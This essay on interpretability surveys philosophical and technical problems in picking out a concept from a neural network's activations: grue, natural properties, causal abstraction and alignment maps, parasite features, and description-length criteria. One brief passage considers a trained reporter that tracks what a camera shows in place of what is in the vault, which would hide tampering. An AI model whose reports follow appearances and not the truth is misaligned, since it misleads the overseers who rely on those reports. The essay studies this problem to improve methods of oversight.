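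Grue-like readouts and permuted interpretations both pass every check that people have made. Each label for a readout belongs to a particular fine state, and two readouts that fit all the existing labels give different answers for some other state, so one more label there would separate them. Permuted interpretations make exactly the same sentences true, so, as Putnam argued, even a complete list of true sentences would not decide between them.

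A similar argument applies to beliefs and desires. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, imagines interpreting a person by assigning each possible world a probability and a desirability, so that the person's behaviour comes out as reasonable given the evidence. Take two worlds in which the person has the same evidence and does the same things, but in one of them everything the person never observes is horrible. A sensible interpretation might be:

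- pleasant world: probability 0.9, desirability 10
- horrible world: probability 0.1, desirability −10

Together these contribute 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 to the expected value of the person's behaviour. Swapping the two pairs of numbers gives a person who expects the horrible world and wants it, but the contribution is still 8 and the predicted behaviour is the same. This example is closer to the problem of reading an AI system's beliefs than the sentence about the cat is, because observers of an AI system also begin with its inputs and behaviour.

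### The symmetry between green and grue

An obvious complaint about "grue" is that its definition is a patchwork, joining one condition for examined things to another for the rest. Goodman replied that this depends on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" be the mirror image of "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" and "blue" to be the patchwork:

| Word | Applies to things examined before t that are | Applies to other things that are |
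|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The same holds for the panel. The readout g agrees with c on labelled settings and reverses it elsewhere. The same two-case rule defines c from g, so neither definition is more of a patchwork than the other.

Richard Swinburne answered that people can tell whether something is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue without knowing whether t has passed. This does seem to be a real difference, since a green detector only needs to respond to light, while a grue detector also needs a clock or a record of what people have examined. The symmetry between the pairs of words is exact, but it is hard to maintain for a whole science. Someone would have to rewrite the rest of physics to match, with a "grue" version of wavelength and of everything that depends on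 it. If the rewritten physics agreed with ordinary physics about every observation, the two would no longer be rivals.

For a readout, the model's variables play the role of the rest of physics. If the system stores the twenty switch positions, computing c requires only a count, while computing g requires a count and a list of 1,000 settings. If the system instead stores g(s) and a mark for labelled settings, it can read g off directly. Anyone who calls a readout gerrymandered must therefore specify the variables, because the judgment depends on them just as the length of a description depends on the language.

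### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution was to look at how people have used words. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have extended generalisations containing it to new cases. They have often done this with "green" and almost never with "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman recommends the one with the better entrenched predicates. By this standard, "at least 11 are on" is also preferable to "at least 11 but no more than 16 are on", since people often use simple thresholds, for instance to decide whether a meeting has a quorum.

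One difficulty is that the record reflects which predicate people used, and a different choice would have served them equally well. Before t, a prediction that the next emerald would be grue was right whenever a prediction that it would be green was right. Goodman would not have counted this as a flaw, because he thought that rules of inference, including deductive ones, are justified by fitting the practice they describe. He therefore saw no further question about why the practice should succeed. W. V. Quine did want an answer, and suggested natural selection, since creatures whose inborn sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to leave fewer descendants. That may explain human success with colours and animals, but it gives less reason for confidence in areas unfamiliar to our ancestors, such as sorting neural network activations.

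Also, entrenchment is a standard for choosing between words, but people need to choose a function of activations. They already know that they want "the diamond is in the vault" and not some grue-like variant. If they could describe in words how a readout sorts every situation, entrenchment might help them judge the description. But people doubt a readout when they don't know how it sorts unlabelled situations, and functions of activations have no history of use to compare.

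### Natural properties

Lewis instead treats the difference between green and grue as a feature of the world. He starts with the same abundance of concepts, since he counts any class of things as a property, however arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that each set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property of belonging to that set. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties can't show that two things are alike.

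For any two different settings of the panel, exactly half of the 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> concepts assign both the same value. By that measure, a panel with 12 switches on is no more similar to one with 11 on than to one with every switch off.

Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties account for what things can cause. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural, and in *Putnam's Paradox* Lewis explains how much less by the length of the chain of definitions that links them to the most natural ones. He ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things. Even the class of grue things ranks far above an arbitrary collection.

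Natural properties also help to fix what words refer to. On this view, the correct interpretation best balances making people's beliefs true with assigning natural referents. An interpretation on which "cat" refers to cats in some worlds and cherries in others makes the same sentences true as the ordinary interpretation does, but it is worse because its referent is less natural. People can still refer to grue things, as in this section, but they have to do something special.

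Lewis applies the idea to Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. If a person's past sums all used small numbers, they don't show that the person meant addition rather than quaddition. Lewis replies that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so the person counts as meaning addition unless they do something that counts in favour of quaddition. The same reasoning would favour "at least 11 are on" over "at least 11 but no more than 16 are on".

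Putnam replies to any such constraint that it is just more theory to be interpreted. If someone proposes that words refer to natural properties, a permutation can reinterpret "natural" along with all the other words. Lewis objects that the constraint requires the referents to be natural, and making the sentence "the referents are natural" come out true is not enough. A similar distinction applies to readouts. Adding labelled answers to the question "is this the intended readout?" only supplies more labels, and some grue-like function fits those as well. A limit on which functions the training procedure can produce is a different kind of constraint, because no relabelling can get around it.

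Lewis is willing to let a philosopher treat naturalness as primitive and unanalysed, which is close to making importance a basic feature of the world, an idea Newman thought absurd. Putnam called such talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis answers that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special, so anyone who takes physics at face value has accepted the distinction. This is persuasive for charge and mass, but less so for "the diamond is in the vault", since nobody has written out the chain of definitions that leads to it from physical properties.

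Philosophers also dispute the account of reference. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds that Lewis's use of naturalness commits him to implausible claims, and looks for versions that avoid them. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, calls the theory unattractive and argues that it was never Lewis's considered view. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride dispute that historical claim.

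For the selection question, the main limitation of Lewis's argument is that he only has to show that some constraint exists, whereas a developer choosing between two readouts has to identify the constraint and apply it. Lewis can argue that people evidently do refer to cats, so some constraint must be at work, whether or not anyone can identify it. He mentions that many philosophers would look to the causal chains that lead from things to the people who talk about them. He prefers to count such chains among the descriptions that speakers associate with a word, but a causal constraint has a practical advantage for neural networks because researchers can change the activations and observe what happens.

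## Requiring the function to respect cause and effect

When a system stores both a running count and a record of switch 7, labels may not show which one a readout uses, but researchers can find out by changing each separately. Suppose the system lights a lamp when the count reaches 11. Changing the stored count from 9 to 12 turns the lamp on, but changing the record of switch 7 has no effect. The same kind of experiment shows when a system stores the twenty positions but never uses them, because changing the stored positions doesn't affect its behaviour.

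This suggests a stronger requirement than definability. A readout should return the right value when the model runs normally, and changing what it reads should change the model's behaviour the way a change in the concept would.

### Causal abstraction

To apply this test, researchers need to say which effects they expect. They do this by proposing an algorithm, which is a simpler causal model with a few named variables and a rule for computing each one. An intervention overrides the rule for a variable, sets the variable to a chosen value, and lets everything else run as usual. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H in which matching interventions have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write one of its most general versions as

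τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>).

Here i is an intervention on the detailed model L, and Run gives the values of all the variables after it. The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers. Researchers therefore get the same result whether they intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm. If the only intervention allowed is choosing the input, the condition just requires that each of the algorithm's variables can be defined from the network.

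### An interchange intervention on four switches

Take a panel of four switches and the question "do switches 1 and 2 match if and only if switches 3 and 4 match?" One algorithm for answering it has two intermediate variables:

- B₁: switches 1 and 2 match
- B₂: switches 3 and 4 match

It answers yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. A small network, simplified from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard, answers the same question with four hidden units. Write x₁ to x₄ for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and recall that a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

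h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first two switches match and 1 if they don't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the last two. The network answers yes if the two sums are equal.

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it has on another input, the source. To test whether h₁ and h₂ together play the role of B₁, researchers copy the value of B₁ from source to base in the algorithm, do the same for h₁ and h₂ in the network, and compare the answers.

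| Run | Switches | B₁ | B₂ | h₁ to h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1101 | yes | no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 1000 | no | yes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| Base with B₁ from source | 1101 | no | no | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes |

The algorithm and the network both change their answer to yes, although both had answered no on the base and on the source.

One success proves little, because a wrong matching can also pass a single test. If the researchers had wrongly matched B₁ with h₃ and h₄, copying those two units would have given 0, 0, 0, 0, and the network's answer would again have been yes. They therefore repeat the comparison on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the intervention. Over all 256 pairs of settings, the correct matching scores 100% and the wrong one scores 50%.

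### Alignment maps

In this example, each variable has its own units, but trained networks often spread information about one variable over many units, and a single unit may carry information about several variables. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They assign some of the coordinates to each variable in the algorithm, copy those coordinates from source to base, and use φ<sup>−1</sup> to turn the result back into activations, from which the network continues. An alignment map thus includes a readout and also provides a way to write a new value into the network.

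Atticus Geiger and others developed a method called distributed alignment search to find such maps. Researchers first decide which coordinates belong to which variable. They then train φ by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the network's answers after each exchange match the algorithm's. Finally, they measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs held out of training. The method compares only the final answers, and researchers treat good agreement as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

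In the original version of the method, φ was a rotation of the activation space, which is a linear function. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues, whose result on injectivity came up earlier, wanted to know what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

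1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could put them in a numbered list, even an infinite one.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to assign a separate unit to each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the computation, with at least one spare unit in every layer.
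5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that copy in values the network can itself produce, which are the ones researchers normally use.

The four switches are enough to show how the proof works. There are 16 inputs, so a layer has 16 ordinary states. We can number these states from 0 to 15 by reading the switches as a binary number, so the base 1101 is state 13 and the source 1000 is state 8. Suppose φ gives state k the coordinates (k, k), and the first coordinate is assigned to B₁. That coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines B₁.

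Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (8, 13). No input produces this combination in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations φ<sup>−1</sup> returns for it. Because the combination identifies both inputs, we can calculate the algorithm's answer and choose any unused activations that make the rest of the network output it. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Once we do this for all 240 mixed combinations, the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

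For real networks, Sutter and colleagues construct φ layer by layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the layer's complete state. This is possible because there are only countably many states to identify but uncountably many real numbers. The construction also cannot run out of unused activations, because if one setting makes the network clearly favour an answer, all sufficiently similar settings do too, and there are uncountably many of those.

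The method works for any algorithm because the person who constructs φ carries out the algorithm and stores the results in the map. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into an answer. So even if the map passes every interchange test, the attribution question remains open. For twenty switches, the map would need about 1.1 trillion mixed combinations.

Some of the assumptions are mild. Text and digital images are countable, and modern networks have enough units for most proposed algorithms. The assumption about different activations is plausible for transformers but can fail in other networks. The third assumption can fail when a language model has a large vocabulary and a narrow final layer, so that some tokens can never be its top prediction, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is uncommon in practice.

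A network that is right 99% of the time doesn't meet the fifth assumption. One could define the task as whatever the network does, but any algorithm for that task would have to reproduce the network's mistakes. The proof also relies on unlimited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, too few to give each of the 1,048,576 settings of twenty switches its own value.

### What trained alignment maps find

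The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. Their main task was a larger version of the four-switch question. Each input is four lists of four numbers, and the network must answer whether "the first two lists are equal" and "the last two lists are equal" have the same truth value. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units to over 99% accuracy. They then compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity (which uses the units as they are), linear maps, and non-linear maps built as small reversible neural networks.

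With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The non-linear results therefore give no reason to place the computation in the early layers, though a researcher using linear maps might have concluded that the network computes the equalities there and then combines them.

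They also applied the maps to networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The accuracy of simpler maps rose as the network trained.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate a condition on three equalities, P, Q and R, which one can write in two equivalent ways:

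- (P and Q) or (Q and R)
- Q and (P or R)

The first version suggests an algorithm whose intermediate variables are "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second suggests one whose intermediate variables are Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm by rewarding it for giving that algorithm's answers under interventions. Linear maps then matched the first algorithm to the network almost perfectly, but matched the second with an accuracy of about 75%. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm, linear maps matched the second almost perfectly and the first with an accuracy of about 65%. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms to both networks almost perfectly, so they could not identify which algorithm a network had learned. This seems to be stronger evidence than the results on random networks, because here the test failed to distinguish two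 plausible algorithms.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people, say Ana and Ben, and ends with "Ben gave it to". The correct continuation is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models at four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

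Of the four models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps still matched the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect at random initialisation. After full training, it was weaker for the two small models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make the information harder for a map to extract.

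The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved near-perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance, which makes the linear result look more informative. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

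One algorithm for the equality task copies the first list of numbers into its intermediate variable and makes all the comparisons later. Its interchange intervention accuracy stayed near 50% with every map tried, including non-linear ones, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. With 1.28 million training examples, accuracy did not exceed 55% even on the training examples themselves. With only 1,000, the same kind of map reached over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it could store a small table but not a large one. A search of 1.28 million inputs found no two with the same activations, so the network had kept the information needed to tell them apart, but it had moved some of them very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both equalities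 was 0.00033, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not. Telling apart two inputs with the same equalities therefore required a very precise map. So a limit on the map's capacity can make the test reject an algorithm, even when that limit comes from a practical choice rather than a view about how networks represent concepts.

### Parasite features

Linear maps cannot send each mixed combination to an arbitrary destination, so the theorem's construction does not work with them. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still make a network appear to use a concept that plays no part in its computation.

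They begin with a thought experiment about an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. One direction in some layer controls the choice. They add a neuron to that layer with the value −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. They then consider an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

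Write the activations as a pair, with the gender neuron first and the position along the number direction second. Negative positions produce "is" and positive ones produce "are". Suppose the two subjects have these activations:

- "the man": (−1, −0.5)
- "the woman": (1, −0.5)

An alignment map can use the sum of the two numbers as one coordinate and their difference as the other, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from a change of scale. If "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, copying the sum changes it from −1.5 to 0.5 and leaves the difference at −0.5. The only pair with that sum and difference is (0, 0.5), so the model now produces "are". The intervention took information about gender from a neuron that affects nothing and used it to change the model's state along a direction that affects the verb but doesn't record gender. This makes gender appear to control the verb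 when it doesn't.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the combined coordinate a parasite feature. It joins two directions that operate independently when the model runs normally:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs that have some property from those that don't.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when researchers move the activations far enough along it.

They don't formally define "independently", but suggest two signs of it. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the point at which steering alters the output.

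A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Other linear maps can read along the discriminative direction and write along the steering direction, multiplying the signal by some factor λ on the way. When the two directions are perpendicular, copying the coordinate moves the base along the steering direction by λ times the gap between source and base along the discriminative direction. The factor must be large enough for an exchange between inputs with different properties to change the output, and small enough for an exchange between inputs with the same property to leave it alone. Both hold if

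(M + T) / 2D < λ < G / W.

With positions measured from a midpoint, the letters stand for:

- D: the least distance of any input from the midpoint along the discriminative direction
- W: the widest spread among inputs with the same property along that direction
- T: how far along the steering direction a state must be to fix the output
- M: the greatest distance of any ordinary state from the midpoint along the steering direction
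- G: the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold T on either side

If D = 1, W = 0.2, T = 0.1, M = 0.5 and G = 0.4, any λ between 0.3 and 2 works. The condition requires inputs to form two tight, well-separated groups, but it doesn't require the network to use the difference between them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions because rotations cannot amplify the signal.

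They then looked for parasite features in trained language models. Their maps rotate the whole layer and apply a further linear change to two coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the agreement task, subject gender was supposed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The score is the logarithm of how much an intervention multiplies the odds of the target verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new maps (multiplying the odds by about 17) and 2.03 with rotations (about 8). In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 with the new maps and 2.53 with rotations, so rotations did just as well.

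Ordinary runs are enough to refute this algorithm, because the models continue "the woman" with a singular verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that the example is harmless, since nobody would propose such an algorithm, but their addition task is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units column to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might contain a variable for this carry. If they do, replacing the carry of one in 27 + 64 with the carry of zero from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers more than 99% of two-digit sums correctly. The slightly richer maps succeeded, most strongly at layer 20.

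Two further tests suggest that this success was spurious. Removing the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13, so the two coordinates may matter slightly more than random ones. But addition clearly did not depend on them much. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop isn't conclusive.)

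The other test seems more persuasive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that used the presence or absence of a carry to change the answer by n, for each n from 1 to 9. Carrying in ordinary addition never changes an answer by 3 or 7. Yet the maps worked for every n, as they had for 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. If a method finds a "carry three" variable as easily as a "carry ten" variable, it gives little reason to think the model contains either. The model may still represent the real carry in some other form, perhaps a non-linear one.

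### Generalisation and limits on the maps

One reply to the theorem is that a map can exist without being learnable from limited data or working on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves, and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test prompts differed but could contain the same names. When they used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model with 410 million parameters, so the test removed a false match. On the fully trained model, where a match was at least plausible, non-linear maps still achieved a perfect match and linear ones did reasonably well.

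This makes generalisation a useful requirement, but how useful depends on how much the test differs from the training data. The scores above 80% on random networks in the equality task were also measured on inputs the maps had not seen. Some parasite features also still work when the vocabulary changes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to make a review's topic control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The nouns and adjectives in the test were all new, but the intervention still made the target sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. A real distinction between topics and a real direction for sentiment both carry over to new words, so a map that joins them does too.

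Makelov and others had earlier raised a narrower version of the problem. They described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention joins a direction that has no effect on the output to one that is normally dormant. Wu and others replied that using a direction without downstream effects isn't necessarily a fault, because a faithful representation may lie partly along one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that this reply weakens the original objection. They object instead that the map joins two unrelated things, which can happen even when the network uses both for other purposes.

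Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the theory never required them to accept every map. Geiger, Harding and Icard place the issue in an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only that some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states preserve the transitions between them. Because of "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard develop that idea with causal abstraction. They treat the question of which maps to allow as a further one for the theory. They also warn that lax constraints may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that the way to study these issues is through generalisation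 and prediction.

This reply defends causal abstraction as a framework, since the theorem applies only when the maps are unrestricted. But it also means that researchers must judge which readouts are reasonable and cannot rely on interventions alone. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which allowing only linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores in another form, while allowing arbitrary non-linear maps lets almost any algorithm pass. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. A higher score cannot settle the choice, because in the addition experiment slightly more flexible maps produced a convincing carry variable and nine absurd ones.

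## Requiring the function to be simple

Researchers could allow maps and readouts of every kind, not just linear ones, and favour those with short descriptions. A gerrymandered readout seems to need a long list of special cases, while "at least 11 are on" fits on one line.

### Description length

The description length of a readout is the number of bits in the shortest program that takes a fine state and returns the readout's value. This is a form of Kolmogorov complexity, which textbooks usually define for strings of bits. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) also defines it for functions.

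Any readout for the twenty switches can be a table with one bit per setting, which takes 1,048,576 bits plus a short instruction for finding the entry. Some readouts need far less. The programs below are in Python, at 8 bits per character, and s is a list of twenty 0s and 1s. (Python counts from 0, so s[6] is switch 7.)

| Readout | Program | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| At least 11 are on | `lambda s:sum(s)>10` | 144 |
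| At least 11 but no more than 16 are on | `lambda s:10<sum(s)<17` | 168 |
| Switch 7 is on | `lambda s:s[6]` | 104 |

These figures are upper limits, since someone might find a shorter program. There is no general method for computing the exact length of the shortest program.

Readouts with short programs are extremely rare. There is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are fewer than 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs under 1,000 bits. Each computes at most one readout, and the panel has 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> readouts. By the same count, fewer than one readout in 2<sup>1,000</sup> has a program more than 1,000 bits shorter than the table.

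### Choosing the shortest readout that fits

A simplicity rule selects the shortest readout that agrees with all the labels. This rejects the readout g, which is correct on 1,000 labelled settings and wrong on all the others. A program for g has to identify the labelled settings, which takes about 11,500 bits if people chose them at random. Goodman's "grue" is a closer competitor, because including "before 2036" in a definition adds only a few dozen bits.

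In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses a theorem of Leslie Valiant to show why a limit on length helps with new cases. Suppose there are N candidate readouts, one of them correct, and people label

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

settings at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the labels is right about at least a share 1 − ε of all settings. The proof is short. A candidate that is wrong more often than that survives m random labels with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, and there are at most N such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below N(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

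There are fewer than 2<sup>150</sup> readouts with programs under 150 bits. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen settings, they can be 99% sure that every such readout that fits the labels is right about at least 89% of all settings. About 10,900 labels raise that to 99% of settings. If people admit programs of up to 1,000 bits, 1,000 labels let them be equally sure of only about 30% of settings, which is worse than guessing.

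The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same random source as the labelled ones, and Aaronson considers this its most serious drawback. In the earlier example, switch 7 happened to be on in exactly those of the thousand labelled cases where at least 11 switches were on. "Switch 7 is on" takes 104 bits and the intended readout takes 144, so the simplicity rule wrongly selects "switch 7 is on", which is correct in only about 59% of all settings. A length penalty on a trained reporter has the same weakness if "what the camera shows" is shorter to compute than "what is in the vault".

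Even when the intended readout is the shortest, a wrong one may be only slightly longer. Changing 17 to 20 in the second program gives a readout that is wrong only when all twenty switches are on. This readout is 24 bits longer than the intended one, the same as the version with 17, which is wrong in 1,351 settings. Adding an exception at an arbitrary setting takes about 20 bits to specify the setting, plus a few to reverse the answer. For a concept like "the diamond is in the vault", nobody knows the length of the shortest program to within thousands of bits, so a difference of 24 bits would be impossible to detect.

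Mistakes in the labels make exceptions more attractive. If people mislabel one of the 1,000 settings, only a readout with an exception there fits every label. The minimum description length principle avoids this by charging for errors instead of forbidding them. As Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write it, the total cost of describing data D with a model M is

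L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M).

Here M is the readout and D is the set of labels. Saying which of 1,000 labels is wrong takes about 10 bits, half as many as naming a setting, so the shortest description is the plain readout with one label marked as a mistake. But the shortest description would be the same if that label were correct and the concept really had an exception there, so a single accurate label from a rare case of tampering would count as noise.

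### What the model contributes

Description length also offers an answer to the attribution question, whether the model supplies the concept or the readout does the work. Researchers can compare the shortest readout that starts from the model's state with the shortest program that starts from the raw input:

saving = (length from the raw input) − (length from the model's state).

*Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* uses the same kind of subtraction to measure how much of one string someone can obtain from another.

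For the system that stores the twenty positions like a photograph, the state is the raw input, so the saving is zero. For the system that keeps a running count k, the readout is `lambda k:k>10`, which takes 104 bits instead of 144 and saves 40. If the system stores each setting under a randomly assigned code number, the readout needs a table of about a million bits, so the saving is about minus one million. The concept can be defined from the state of any of these three systems, so definability alone cannot separate them.

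A positive saving does not show that the model contains the concept itself. If the raw input is a video of the panel, a program that starts from pixels has to locate each switch and tell whether it is on, which takes far more than 144 bits. A system that has turned the video into twenty stored switch positions saves nearly all of those bits, although it has never counted anything.

The saving is also limited to at most the description length of the model plus a small constant. Running the model and then applying the readout to its state is one way to get from the raw input to the concept, so the length from the raw input is at most the length from the state plus the length of a program for the model, up to that constant. This limit is high for a network with billions of learned weights, but for a system that follows a short rule the saving is always small, even if the system runs the rule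 for years.

A program can be short and still take far too long to run. For example, a program that decides whether White can force a win from a given chess position by trying every continuation needs perhaps a few thousand bits, but would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. A model that had somehow worked out the answer and stored it would shorten the concept's description by at most those few thousand bits, while a model that had memorised a million random facts could shorten the description of those facts by a million bits. The alignment map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues also has a short description if running time is ignored. A program could identify the two inputs, run the proposed algorithm and search for activations that produce its answer, which takes little more text than describing the network and the algorithm. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton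 or Hamiltonian?* (2010) describes a similar problem in physics, where a state with a short description counts as likely however long the program takes to produce it. Limiting running time would be a separate requirement.

### The choice of language

Every length above depends on Python. The main reassurance is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, there is a constant C such that

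|K<sub>P</sub>(r) − K<sub>Q</sub>(r)| ≤ C for every readout r,

where K<sub>P</sub>(r) is the description length of r in P. The proof is that anyone can write an interpreter in P for programs in Q. Putting the interpreter in front of a Q program makes a P program, so the cost of switching is at most the length of the interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, whose measures differ by at most one fixed constant for all strings.

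The constant does not depend on the readout, but it can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two readouts. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language that is just like an existing one except that a very short command runs some chosen long program. If we add to Python a one-character command for "at least 11 but no more than 16 are on", that readout takes 8 bits, while the intended one still takes about 144. The theorem holds for the new language, with a constant of at most a few hundred bits. But the simplicity rule now selects the rival readout, so the choice of programming language brings back the grue problem.

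The theorem guarantees that two readouts keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2C, since switching languages can lengthen one by C and shorten the other by C. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If he was right, every reasonable language ranks the intended readout ahead of g, because their lengths differ by more than 11,000 bits. The intended readout and "no more than 16" differ by only 24 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee their order. Someone could also build a language around g that makes C exceed 11,000 bits, and then the theorem would not guarantee the order of the intended readout and g either.

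Aaronson accepts that the choice between green and grue as basic words could affect predictions about emeralds, but he calls this a "small-n effect", which matters less as the learning problem grows. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and use it from then on. This is a good reply if one language has to serve thousands of concepts, because the length added by the dictionary is then spread over all of them. It helps less with a single readout for a single network, because that problem doesn't grow.

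He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express. Suppose a language can only join statements about single switches with "and" and "or". Writing "at least 11 are on" as a list of alternatives would require naming every group of eleven switches, and there are 167,960 of them. A language with addition captures a pattern that the list leaves out, so it offers more than a handier vocabulary.

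Another reply is that the choice of language stops mattering once there are enough data. Solomonoff's method of prediction gives simpler hypotheses more weight from the start, and versions based on different languages come to agree as evidence accumulates. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth objects that no computer can run the exact method and that computable approximations do not always converge. Readouts also face a simpler problem, since people cannot keep adding labels for cases they cannot observe.

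People could also agree on one language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a shared reference machine, chosen to keep the constants small. That would let researchers compare their figures, but it wouldn't show that the shortest readout in the agreed language is the one they want. Lewis's natural properties would supply a privileged vocabulary if someone could list them.

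### Concepts with long definitions

The intended readout might also be long in every reasonable language. Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that the concepts of economics and psychology have no tidy counterparts in physics. His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would have to be "wildly disjunctive", a long series of unrelated alternatives joined by "or".

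Fodor believed that such a description exists. He held that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and concluded that some physical predicate must be true of exactly those events. An immortal "econophysicist" might find it after history had ended, but could confirm it only by checking the cases one by one. It would probably fail for kinds of money that people could have used but never did. In the terms used here, Fodor accepted mere definability but denied that the readout is simple.

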